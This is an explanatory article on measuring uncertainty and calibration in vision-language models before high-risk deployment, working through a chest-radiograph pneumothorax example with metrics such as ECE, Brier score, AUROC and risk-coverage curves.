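# Uncertainty and calibration in large multimodal models before high-risk deployment

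## Multimodal models and the decision to trust an answer

A large multimodal model, also called a vision-language model (VLM) or multimodal LLM, is a generative model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts, answer questions about medical scans and draft radiology reports. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the same kind of input but outputs motor commands for a robot. Both kinds of model make mistakes, and in a hospital or on a road some of those mistakes injure people. Anyone who deploys one in these settings needs a rule for deciding, for each output, whether to act on it or hand the case to a person or a safe fallback.

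Suppose a hospital gives a multimodal model a frontal chest radiograph and asks whether it shows a pneumothorax. A pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse partly or wholly. On a frontal radiograph it typically appears as a sharp black region along the edge of the lung, according to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025), and it can be life-threatening if nobody recognises it promptly. If the model answers "No", the hospital's software must either accept that answer or pass the radiograph to a radiologist.

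### How the model arrives at "No"

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes two components that developers add so that the model can also read images. A visual encoder cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch's pixels into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. Several layers of self-attention then update each vector using all the others. A connector converts the results into vectors of the size the language model requires. The language model receives these vectors, called visual tokens, together with the tokens of the question.

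The encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence of encoding, merging and projecting in a newer model. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) presents Google's medical version of Gemma 3, which keeps Gemma 3's design but uses an encoder retrained on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs to better distinguish subtle differences. A pneumothorax can cover very few tokens. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) reports that in one public collection where a radiologist outlined each case, the median outline covers 0.8% of the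 image, which is the area of about two tokens.

The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the network assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary (262,000 entries in MedGemma). The software picks the most probable entry, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and the chosen token joins the input for the next step. If $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $x$ for the question and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ for the tokens of the answer, then

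$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v,x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},v,x).$$

Every answer comes with probabilities the model has already computed, but these don't give the chance that the answer is true. Training adjusts the network to make the text in the training examples probable. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, covers the text tokens but not the visual ones, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that this loss contains no incentive to preserve what the visual tokens originally encoded. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, training never changes the visual encoder. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a first stage that trains only the connector and a second that trains the connector and the language model.

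The probability a model assigns to "No" measures how well "No" continues the text, given the image and the model's training data. If most training reports mention no pneumothorax, the model can favour "No" while relying little on the X-ray.

Confidence is also harder to measure for longer answers. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.95, their product is only 0.36, even though no single token was doubtful. The probability of a single claim is also split among its possible wordings, such as "Yes", "There is a pneumothorax" and "A pneumothorax is present". In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) call confidence estimates for generative multimodal models "not well defined" and warn that the product of token probabilities can severely understate confidence. Researchers have built several better scores from these probabilities, but each score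 has to be tested.

### What counts as an error

On a yes/no or multiple-choice question, any answer that differs from the answer key is an error. Google tests MedGemma this way on retinal photographs, with five grades of diabetic eye disease as the options. But a model can choose the correct answer without using the image. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model from late 2025, answered 85.3% of the image-based questions correctly with the images and 74.3% without them.

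Free-text answers are hard to grade by exact matching. "Collapsed right lung" and "right-sided pneumothorax" may both be right, but exact matching would mark one of them wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues had a second language model compare each answer with ten reference answers written by people. Google scored some of MedGemma's answers by their overlap with the reference text. Different grading methods give different error rates for the same outputs, and when a confidence score is evaluated against those grades, any grading mistakes carry over into the evaluation.

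A radiology report is harder still to judge because it contains many claims, and it can be right about fluid around the lung but wrong about air there. The model generates it with the same token-by-token procedure, as *CWCD* (2026) describes. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked three thoracic radiologists to grade reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. One grade marked unacceptable, clinically significant misses, and another marked hallucinations, meaning statements that no single frontal film could support, such as a comparison with an earlier scan.

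| Source of the report | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

The top of the ranking deserves some caution because two of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes AIRead, and a doctors' strike had overloaded the radiologists. Lingshu, a medical model from Alibaba, wrote more clearly than the radiologists but made three times as many serious misses, so clear writing is not a sign of a trustworthy report. Its reports also missed all nine pneumothoraces in the study, yet when Kale and Bajwa asked Lingshu directly whether a pneumothorax was present, it found 67% of 432 cases. The gap has no single explanation, since the patients and reference standards differed and nine cases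 are few. It is still reason enough not to assume that a result for one type of output holds for another.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs movements, and an error is a movement that fails the task or does harm. Each command changes the scene in which the next one is carried out, so damage can occur before anyone can review the output.

### Accepting and deferring

A confidence score is a number that accompanies an output and is meant to rise with the chance that the output is correct. Kale and Bajwa take theirs from the first token of the answer. They look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", add up spellings that differ only in capital letters, and compute

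$$P(\text{Yes})=\frac{P_{\text{Yes}}}{P_{\text{Yes}}+P_{\text{No}}}.$$

If this comes to 0.03 for the film in the example, the model's answer is "No" with a confidence of 0.97.

The hospital also sets a threshold, say 0.95. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the answer, so the "No" goes into the record and the film leaves the urgent queue. If the score falls short, the system defers, passing the case to a person or another system. The fallback policy is the rule for what happens next. For example, the film might go to a radiologist who must read it within half an hour, or the patient might go for an ultrasound scan.

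If the system accepts a wrong "No", a patient with a collapsing lung goes untreated, while a wrong "Yes" may lead to unnecessary tests or treatment. Deferring a correct answer does no direct harm but takes up a radiologist's time, which can cancel out the model's entire benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues required BLIP2, a 2023 model, to be right on at least 90% of the everyday image questions it answered. With a simple threshold, it answered only about 4% of the questions and withheld 94% of its correct answers. Newer models are more accurate, but the trade-off remains. Deferral also helps only if the fallback does better than the model on the deferred cases, which depends on why the model was unsure.

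### Doubt in the model and doubt in the film

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model has not learned, and more or better training could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, and more training on the same kind of input does not reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the flip of a fair coin, where nobody can predict heads with more than 50% confidence.

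Kale and Bajwa tested models on radiographs showing 432 pneumothoraces. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose open model, detected none of them, while Lingshu, the same model after further training on medical data, detected 67%. A large part of Qwen's error was therefore epistemic. The improvement depends on the kind of medical training, however, since HuatuoGPT-Vision, another medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL, also detected none.

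The other limit is what the film shows. *Chest ultrasound vs. Radiograph for pneumothorax diagnosis performed by emergency healthcare workers* (Bouillon-Minois, Burlet and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 3,171 emergency patients, nearly all of them injured, and used computed tomography (CT) as the reference standard. Chest radiographs detected 48.1% of the pneumothoraces and bedside ultrasound detected 79.4%. The underlying studies were of low quality and their results varied widely. The 51.9% that radiographs missed also includes both cases where the film showed no sign and cases where a reader overlooked a visible one, so the share of pneumothoraces missed because of truly aleatoric uncertainty may be well below half.

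A low detection rate alone does not show whether the uncertainty comes from the image or the model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, found that ChatGPT-5 detected 75 to 79% of large pneumothoraces in children but only 18 to 22% of small ones. Radiologists had confirmed every one of those cases from the radiograph, so the evidence was on the film and the misses came from the model.

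The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner left with two hypotheses, one that the answer is certainly yes and one that it is certainly no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if the term means how many remain. The two kinds are also hard to separate in measurement, since the paper cites experiments in which estimates of them had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. It also argues that the boundary moves once a system can ask for more information. For example, if a pneumothorax cannot be seen on an X-ray, the uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that has only the X-ray, but a hospital could resolve it with an ultrasound.

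The right fallback depends on why the model is uncertain. A radiologist reading the same film can catch a finding that the model never learned to recognize. But if the film itself is ambiguous, a second reading helps little, and the patient needs a different examination.

### Why validation comes first, and why an average is not enough

When the system decides about a film, nobody yet knows the right answer, so the error rates and the threshold have to come from earlier cases in which experts have established the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to choose the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within the limit on a labelled calibration set. Learning from live use instead is slow and dangerous, because an accepted "No" can end the search for a pneumothorax and the miss may surface only when the patient gets worse. Validation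 also applies to a particular version of a model. When Wang and colleagues repeated their test after two months, the public interface had moved on to ChatGPT-5.2. The results had not changed significantly, but the hospital would have had no control over such a change.

Most evaluations report average accuracy, which doesn't show whether some answers are more reliable than others. Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 77 to 79% on a set in which half the children had a pneumothorax. ChatGPT-5 detected about 60% of the cases and correctly answered "No" for about 97% of the healthy children, so a "Yes" was right about 95% of the time and a "No" about 71%. If the same detection rates held in a clinic where 5% of patients have the condition, a "Yes" would be right about half the time and a "No" about 98%. Average accuracy would rise to 95%, the same score as a program that always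 answered "No", but the model would still miss about 40% of pneumothoraces.

Averaging over several diagnoses can mislead in another way. Kale and Bajwa put 6,048 questions about seven findings to five open models, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy, 69.8% against 62.0% for Lingshu. But Lingshu did better on pneumothorax, detecting 67% of cases against MedGemma's 38%. Its pneumothorax accuracy was also higher when healthy films were included, 76.7% against 66.3%. A hospital that chose by the average would have picked the worse of these two models for pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, which detected no pneumothorax at all, averaged 52% and 53% across the seven findings. Guessing gives 50%, so their averages were at least some sign of a problem.

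An average cannot show which individual answers to trust, so a system has to rely on the confidence score for each answer, and Qwen2.5-VL shows how unreliable that score can be. Across the pneumothorax questions, its mean confidence was 97.6% and its accuracy was 50%. On the 432 films that did show a pneumothorax, it gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.026. However the individual scores were spread, that average means at least 74% of those wrong answers had a confidence above 0.9, and a system with its threshold at 0.9 would have accepted them. Kale and Bajwa are two independent researchers working with small open models, and their result does not describe the best current systems. However, the result held across four wordings of the question, with full-resolution images and on a second collection of radiographs, and a version of Qwen ten times larger detected 19 of the 432 cases.

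## Calibration, ranking and acceptance at an error limit

Qwen2.5-VL is 50% accurate on pneumothorax questions, and a hospital could make its confidence match that accuracy by replacing every score with 0.50. The scores would then be calibrated, but no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones because all the scores would be equal. Separating them requires discrimination, or ranking, which means giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones. A hospital also needs to know the acceptance rate at an error limit, which is the share of answers it can use while keeping errors among them below, say, 5%.

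A score can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. For example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and two confidence scores are compared on those same answers. Score A gives every answer 0.80. Score B gives 0.99 to 60 answers, of which 59 are correct, and 0.90 to the other 40, of which 21 are correct.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated score $s$ as one for which

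$$P(\text{correct} \mid s=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

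where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers. Score A has an ECE of 0. Score B has $0.6\times|0.983-0.99|+0.4\times|0.525-0.90|$, which is about 0.15, nearly all of it from the 40 answers at 0.90. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also suggest the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin, which is 0.375 for score B.

Comparing average confidence with average accuracy can hide calibration errors, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Chen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Its mean confidence of 0.757 was close to its accuracy of 0.741, but its ECE was 0.075, and confidence and accuracy differed by 0.246 in its worst bin. Medical questions produce larger errors, mostly in one direction. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil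 and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 2,012 questions about medical images, using the share of 20 repeated answers that agreed as the confidence score. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy in all eight, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate, was right 65% of the time with a mean confidence of 95%.

ECE depends on the sample size and the bins, so its values need some caution. Suppose score A's true success rate is exactly 80%. A test of 100 answers would contain exactly 80 correct ones only about one time in ten, and the measured ECE would average about 0.03. In a bin of ten answers, the measured rate differs from a true rate of 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, so splitting the same data into more bins makes a well-calibrated model look worse. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated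 image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins, and the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. Very wide bins can make ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

These distortions can change which correction a developer chooses. When Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for ten classifiers, the choice matched the one given by their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. A variant that adapts the number of bins to the data matched for seven. The type of bin also affected the results in a medical example from Byun and colleagues. After one correction, stated confidence on open-ended questions had an average error of 0.042 with bins of equal width and 0.100 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. *V-ECE* (2026) drops the bins and measures how much a fitted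 correction improves predictions on held-out data. A poor fit can only lower that estimate, so the method tends to understate miscalibration, which is riskier in a hospital than overstating it.

The Brier score also needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-y_i)^2 .$$

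Score A gets 0.160 and score B gets 0.166, so the Brier score rates them almost equally. The reason becomes clear when the answers are grouped by score. If $n_k$ answers share the score $p_k$ and have accuracy $a_k$, then

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-a_k)^2+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}a_k(1-a_k).$$

The left-hand sum is miscalibration. The right-hand sum is the uncertainty that remains within each group, and it shrinks as the score better separates right answers from wrong ones. Score A has a miscalibration of 0 and a remaining uncertainty of 0.160, while score B has 0.056 and 0.110. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to combining the two quantities when the aim is to compare rankings. They also note that the Brier score only works for scores meant as probabilities. It is still a useful cross-check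 on ECE, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it for that purpose.

### Measuring ranking

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If $i$ is a randomly chosen correct answer and $j$ a randomly chosen wrong one, then

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_i=s_j).$$

Score A ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. For score B there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 59 × 19 = 1,121 of them, and another 458 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.84.

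Ties matter more in practice than this formula suggests, because a threshold accepts either all the answers with a given score or none of them. In the study by Byun and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B had a mean confidence of 0.98 on yes/no questions. Each score was based on 20 repeated answers and so could change only in steps of 0.05. More than half of the answers must therefore have scored the maximum of 1.0, and no threshold could separate them. The model's accuracy on those questions was 77% and its AUROC was 0.55.

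AUROC also gives every pair the same weight, wherever the wrong answer sits in the ranking, so it doesn't show how many answers a hospital could accept at a given error limit. Suppose a score C ranks the same 100 answers without ties, with three wrong answers at the top, then all 80 correct ones, then the other 17 wrong ones. The first three rank above every correct answer, which puts 240 of the 1,600 pairs in the wrong order and gives an AUROC of 1 − 240/1,600 = 0.85, slightly better than score B. At an error limit of 2%, the hospital could accept 60 answers using score B but none using score C, whose error rate never falls below 3/83, or 3.6%. At a limit of 5%, it could accept 84 using score C and still only 60 using score B.

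Traub and colleagues point out that AUROC also does not depend on how often the model is right. A model with 96% accuracy and a useless confidence score could have all its answers accepted at a 5% error limit.

### The risk-coverage curve

To see what a score allows in practice, researchers lower the threshold $\tau$ step by step and record two quantities:

$$a(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau], \qquad r(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}.$$

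The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The acceptance rate is $a$, and $r$ is the selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers. Papers on this subject call the acceptance rate "coverage", so the plot of $r$ against $a$ is known as the risk-coverage curve. The best achievable acceptance rate at an error limit $\varepsilon$ is

$$a^*(\varepsilon)=\max\{a(\tau): r(\tau)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

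With score A, the system can only accept all 100 answers, 20% of them wrong, or defer them all, so at a 5% error limit it must defer them all. With score B, it can accept 60 answers with one error, a selective risk of 1.7%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such results with a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. At 80% accuracy and a 5% limit, a perfect ranking would accept 0.80/0.95, or 84%, of the answers, so better ranking could add at most 24 answers to score B's 60.

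Real scores can fall much further short. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, studied models that choose answers about everyday photographs from a fixed list. The best were more than 70% accurate, but one of them could answer only 6.8% of the questions within a 1% error limit when its own top probability was the score. Using a small separate network, trained to predict correctness from the model's representations of the image, question and answer, raised this to 15.6%. These models are older than today's generative ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that even a fairly accurate model may be able to answer few questions under a strict error limit.

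Some papers summarise the whole curve by the area under it, the AURC. A wrong answer ranked first out of 100 raises every later point on the curve and adds about seven times as much to the AURC as one ranked fiftieth. Traub and colleagues consider this weighting excessive. They propose dividing the accepted errors by all cases instead of by accepted cases, so that score B's single error counts as 1% instead of 1.7%. In the resulting area, the first-ranked error counts only about twice as much as the fiftieth, and using this area changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. Their version suits general comparisons of methods. But a hospital with a 1% limit has good reason to worry about highly ranked errors, and the acceptance rate at that limit is more informative for it than either area, because both areas average over thresholds the hospital would never use.

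That number can be unreliable because it may rest on very few errors. One error in 60 answers is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true error rate of nearly 8%, which is above the 5% limit. Conformal prediction and related methods provide certified thresholds, which add a margin for this sampling error.

### What recalibration can change

Temperature scaling is the most common correction for miscalibration. Before a network outputs probabilities it computes a number called a logit for each option, and the software converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by one positive number $T$:

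$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence without changing the answer. Developers choose $T$ on a labelled calibration set. Guo and colleagues found this one-number correction surprisingly effective on most of their image and document datasets. Platt scaling, a closely related method, fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$, so the corrected score is $\sigma(az+b)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

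Temperature scaling can only reduce score B's ECE from 0.154 to about 0.13, because the two groups need very different corrections. Platt scaling replaces a score $s$ with $\sigma(az+b)$, where $z=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $a\approx1.66$ and $b\approx-3.54$, it turns 0.99 into 0.983 and 0.90 into 0.525, the true rates in the two groups.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accepted at a 5% limit |
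|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.154 | 0.166 | 0.84 | 60 |
| B after Platt scaling | 0 | 0.110 | 0.84 | 60 |

The correction $\varphi$ is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change the AUROC or the acceptance rate. Because $s_i\ge\tau$ exactly when $\varphi(s_i)\ge\varphi(\tau)$, thresholds can select exactly the same sets of answers before and after the correction. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) states the same result. In Byun and colleagues' tests on medical images, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.363 to 0.095 and left AUROC at 0.710.

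Recalibration can still help a hospital that fixed its threshold in advance. With a threshold of 0.90 and the original B scores, the hospital accepts all 100 answers, including 20 errors. After Platt scaling, it accepts 60 answers, including one error. But it could get the same result by raising the threshold to 0.95 and leaving the scores unchanged.

When a question has more than two options, dividing the logits by $T$ can change how images rank by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four options. The first image has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and the second has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. At $T=1$ the model is more confident about the first image. At $T=0.3$ the order reverses, with confidences of 0.594 for the first and 0.771 for the second. A low temperature magnifies the top option's lead over the next most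 likely option, and that lead is small in the first image.

Temperature scaling has no effect on the risk-coverage curve when a model chooses between two options, but it can change the curve when there are more. Whitehead and colleagues wrote that it has no effect, although their models had many options. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that a researcher can make a score look better or worse by rescaling the logits, with no change in accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot describe the possible gains as real but modest. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved ECE but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged.

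A correction that creates ties can make a score less useful for choosing which answers to accept. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with that bin's accuracy. If one bin runs from 0.90 to 1.00, all of score B's answers fall into it and receive 0.80, which turns score B into score A. The ECE drops to zero, but the hospital can no longer accept any answers at a 5% error limit.

Improving the ranking requires information about individual answers that the original score lacks. Byun and colleagues added a measure of how the model's answers shifted with slight changes to the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, combining this measure with agreement among repeated answers raised AUROC from 0.643 to 0.750. On yes/no questions, the gains were inconsistent.

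### Unequal harm and unreliable labels

All the measures so far count a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm as one error each. Suppose a hospital accepts 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and the films include 50 pneumothoraces. The selective risk is 4%, within a 5% limit, whether the model has raised 40 false alarms and missed no pneumothoraces or has missed 40 of the 50. The hospital therefore needs separate limits for accepted "Yes" and "No" answers, and a count of the cases missed.

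Researchers' metrics only partly account for some errors being more harmful than others. Whitehead and colleagues propose a metric that gives 1 point for a fully correct answer, 0 for declining and −*c* for a wrong one. With a penalty of 10, score B averages 0.49 points if the system accepts the top 60 answers and −1.2 if it accepts all 100. But the penalty is the same for every wrong answer, so the metric doesn't distinguish a miss from a false alarm. Rabanser and Papernot leave penalties that vary by type of error to future work.

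The measures also depend on the correctness labels, which for free text often come from a language model acting as judge. Byun and colleagues checked their judge against a human expert on 125 answers. The judge rejected 19 of the 77 answers the expert accepted, and the expert found 6 of the judge's 64 accepted answers to be wrong. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the judge's error rates on ordinary answers should be lower. On a broader set of 500 answers, the judge agreed with one larger model 95% of the time and with another 92% of the time.

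Even a judge that good can be too unreliable for a strict limit. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, score B's top 60 will appear to contain about four errors instead of one. The measured risk becomes 6.6%, so the hospital would accept nothing at a 5% limit. Wrongly approving bad answers is more dangerous, because it makes an unsafe threshold look safe.

The effect of grading errors depends on whether they are related to the confidence score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that unrelated errors add noise and can pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any score, whereas related errors do. For example, the product of token probabilities, used as a confidence score, penalises long answers, and so do some word-overlap measures used for grading. A correct but wordy answer can then receive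 both low confidence and a "wrong" label, so the score appears to detect an error. In the paper's tests, answer length alone was a competitive confidence score under several such grading methods but came last when language models did the grading.

Their experiments used text-only questions, and in a comparison on 450 answers, language-model judges agreed best with human graders. The same problem could return if one model both scores confidence and grades the answers, since it may repeat its mistakes. For a medical deployment, it seems prudent to have experts label at least the accepted answers near the threshold and a random sample of the rest.

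### The case for calibration

A hospital with a fixed error limit and enough labelled cases can read its threshold off the risk-coverage curve without calibrated scores. It needs calibrated scores when it weighs the harm of wrong answers against the harm of unnecessary reviews. Suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as eight unnecessary reviews. For an answer with a score of 0.90, the expected harm of accepting is 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 reviews, which is less than one review, so the software accepts. But score B's answers at 0.90 are wrong 47.5% of the time, so the true expected harm is 3.8 reviews. Accepting all 40 does as much harm as 152 reviews, while deferring them would have meant 40 reviews. After Platt scaling, the score is 0.525 and the software defers.

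The hospital could avoid this mistake with a threshold fitted to labelled cases. That stops working when the harm differs between patients, because each level of harm needs its own threshold and some levels will have few past cases to fit one to. With calibrated probabilities, the hospital can use the same calculation for every level of harm. Guo and colleagues add that calibrated probabilities are easier to combine with other evidence, such as readings from a second sensor in a car.

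Average calibration is not enough for these decisions either. In Wang and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-5 was much more reliable when it answered "Yes" than when it answered "No". A constant score of 0.78, close to its average accuracy, would have been almost perfectly calibrated overall but would have overstated the reliability of every "No". Rabanser and Papernot discuss a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall. Score A would fail it if the information available to the model could separate the 60 answers that are 98% reliable from the 40 that are barely more than 50% reliable. A score that nearly meets this standard also has little ranking error.

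## Uncertainty from the image and uncertainty from the question

A multimodal model answers from an image and a question, and a fault in either can make the answer wrong. In the hospital's pneumothorax check, the patient may move during the exposure, which blurs the film and hides the thin edge of the collapsed lung. A question such as "Is the tube in the right place?" is ambiguous if the film shows both a breathing tube and a feeding tube. The image and question may also conflict, as when a doctor asks how large the left pneumothorax is but the film shows one only on the right.

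A model can also guess from the wording alone, for example by answering "Yes" to "Is the heart enlarged?" whatever the X-ray shows. Checking the quality of the image and the question won't detect this guess, because both are fine.

A technician can repeat a blurred film and a doctor can reword an ambiguous question, but if the model is guessing, someone needs to examine the film.

### Detecting a poor image or an unclear question

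*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing uncertainty scores react to each kind of fault. It uses VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. Five annotators per photograph had already marked why people might disagree about the answer. The researchers used these marks to select 150 clean items, 150 with poor images, 150 with invalid or subjective questions, and 122 with questions that the image does not settle. In 113 of those 122, the question could refer to more than one thing.

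AUROC in this test measures how well a score separates faulty items from clean ones, not right answers from wrong ones. One of the best scores was semantic entropy, which samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its AUROC was 0.85 for poor images, 0.89 for poor questions and 0.80 for mismatches between the two. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model from 2026, the values were 0.81, 0.83 and 0.75. Mismatches were the hardest to detect for eight of the nine models.

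Some of this success may come from detecting refusals, which a hospital can notice without an uncertainty score. With Gemma 4 12B, the number of words in the answer separated poor images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor images and 3% of those about clean ones, so answer length was probably a proxy for refusal. When the researchers controlled for length, the AUROC of the best sampling-based score fell to 0.67.

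The researchers also damaged clean inputs in 15 ways. Seven edits changed the image (blur, noise and darkening, for example), five changed the question (such as typos and dropped words), and three created a mismatch between the two, for instance by hiding the object the question was about. Scores rose more often than random variation between samples would explain in 117 of 168 settings for image edits, 61 of 120 for question edits and 16 of 40 for mismatches. The low figure for mismatches should be treated with some caution, because a language model wrote many of the altered questions and nobody checked that they were really ambiguous. In computer-generated scenes, where the researchers could ensure that several objects fitted the description, the share of questions on which scores rose was 28 percentage points higher than after a harmless edit.

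An uncertainty score can rise when an image is blurred without identifying which answers the blur made wrong. In the computer-generated scenes, adding black and white speckles to the image changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from right to wrong on 40.9% of the questions about object attributes. Across all models and edits, the rise in a score separated newly wrong answers from the rest with a median AUROC of 0.60. The score on the damaged input alone did better, at 0.69. It is also more practical in a hospital, where there is usually no clean copy to compare with.

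### Right answers without the image

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model can score by guessing. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes/no questions about chest radiographs, but gave two of the systems only the text. One of these, MedGemma-27B-text, answered 55.3% correctly, more than two multimodal models that had the radiographs. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "Yes". On the questions that asked whether a finding was present, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on present and absent findings, was 49.4%, no better than chance.

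One way to test for such guessing is to remove the image and see whether accuracy drops, but the result depends on what the model does by default without the image. When a photograph of a cat replaced every film, the three multimodal models that normally used the image answered "No" whenever they answered at all, so their accuracy equalled the share of answered questions for which "No" was correct.

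Swapping in another patient's film avoids this problem because the model still sees a radiograph. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same status for the finding and change if the status is opposite. Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers after an opposite-status swap and 22.3% after a same-status swap, so the films did influence it. But it repeated the other 46.4% after the opposite-status swap, when they were no longer correct. Every answer LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, gave was "Yes", regardless of the film.

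### Should confidence fall when the evidence goes?

These results suggest that a confidence score is fit for medical use only if it falls when the relevant image evidence is removed. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to pneumothorax with a confidence of 0.97, and the software accepts the answer. If the model still answers "Yes" at 0.97 after someone covers the dark strip of air at the edge of the lung, the strip contributed nothing to the score. A patient without the strip could have received the same score, and no threshold would separate that false alarm from the true case.

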